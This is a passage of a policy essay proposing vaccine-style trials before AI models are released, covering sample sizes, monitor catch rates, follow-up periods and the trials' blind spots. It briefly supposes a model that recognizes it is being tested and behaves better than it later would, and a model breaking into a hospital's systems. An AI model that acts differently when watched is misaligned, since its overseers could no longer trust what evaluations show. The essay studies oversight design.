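Lowering that figure to one incident a day would take 30 million tasks without a failure. The trial would last more than eight years at 10,000 tasks a day, but only 30 days at a million a day. As in the vaccine trials, adding participants helps much more than adding months when the danger is rare.

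This assumes that the monitors notice every incident. If planted violations show that the monitors catch only half, the plausible rate doubles to 1 in 50,000, or 200 incidents a day. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring would therefore count against the company in a trial like this, and Anthropic could shorten its trial by improving its monitoring.

The FDA chose two months of follow-up because most vaccine reactions appear within about six weeks. For AI, the length should depend on the delay between an incident and its discovery, since the owner of a computer system may not notice an intruder for weeks. The task force's reporting system could supply that figure. If it showed that 90 percent of incidents came to light within three weeks, the regulator might ask for a median follow-up of 30 days. If the tasks were spread evenly over the first 30 days, half of them would be at least 30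 days old on day 45, and the company could apply for release then. Those 45 days are longer than the 30 days of government access in Trump's executive order, which start before trusted partners have used the model.

A 45-day wait would cost a company revenue and delay tools that defenders could use against hackers. If every American company had to wait, none would fall behind another, though all might fall somewhat behind foreign rivals. The rule would also need to define what restarts the wait. Retraining a model should restart it, but if adding a safety filter in the third week did too, a company would have a reason to leave a fault unfixed until after release.

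Vaccine volunteers signed a consent form, but a trial of an AI model would expose people to risk who never agreed to take part. For example, the model could break into a hospital's computers during testing. The company would therefore have to start with isolated tests and widen the model's access in steps, and the board would need the power to stop the trial.

Even a well-run trial would miss a lot. The chosen customers would be mostly honest, so the trial would show little about how criminals might use the model. Hired attackers could fill part of that gap, but a few dozen specialists have less time and are less varied than millions of users. A model that recognized the trial might behave better than it would later. The trial would not cover harm that occurred during training, and it could easily miss a once-in-a-billion-tasks catastrophe. It would also miss slow effects, such as engineers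 losing the skill to check a model's work.

The vaccine trials had similar gaps, and doctors filled some of them by reporting rare reactions after release. An AI company could also monitor for incidents after release and withdraw a model from its servers within minutes. If anyone can download the model's weights, monitoring might still reveal the danger, but nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.
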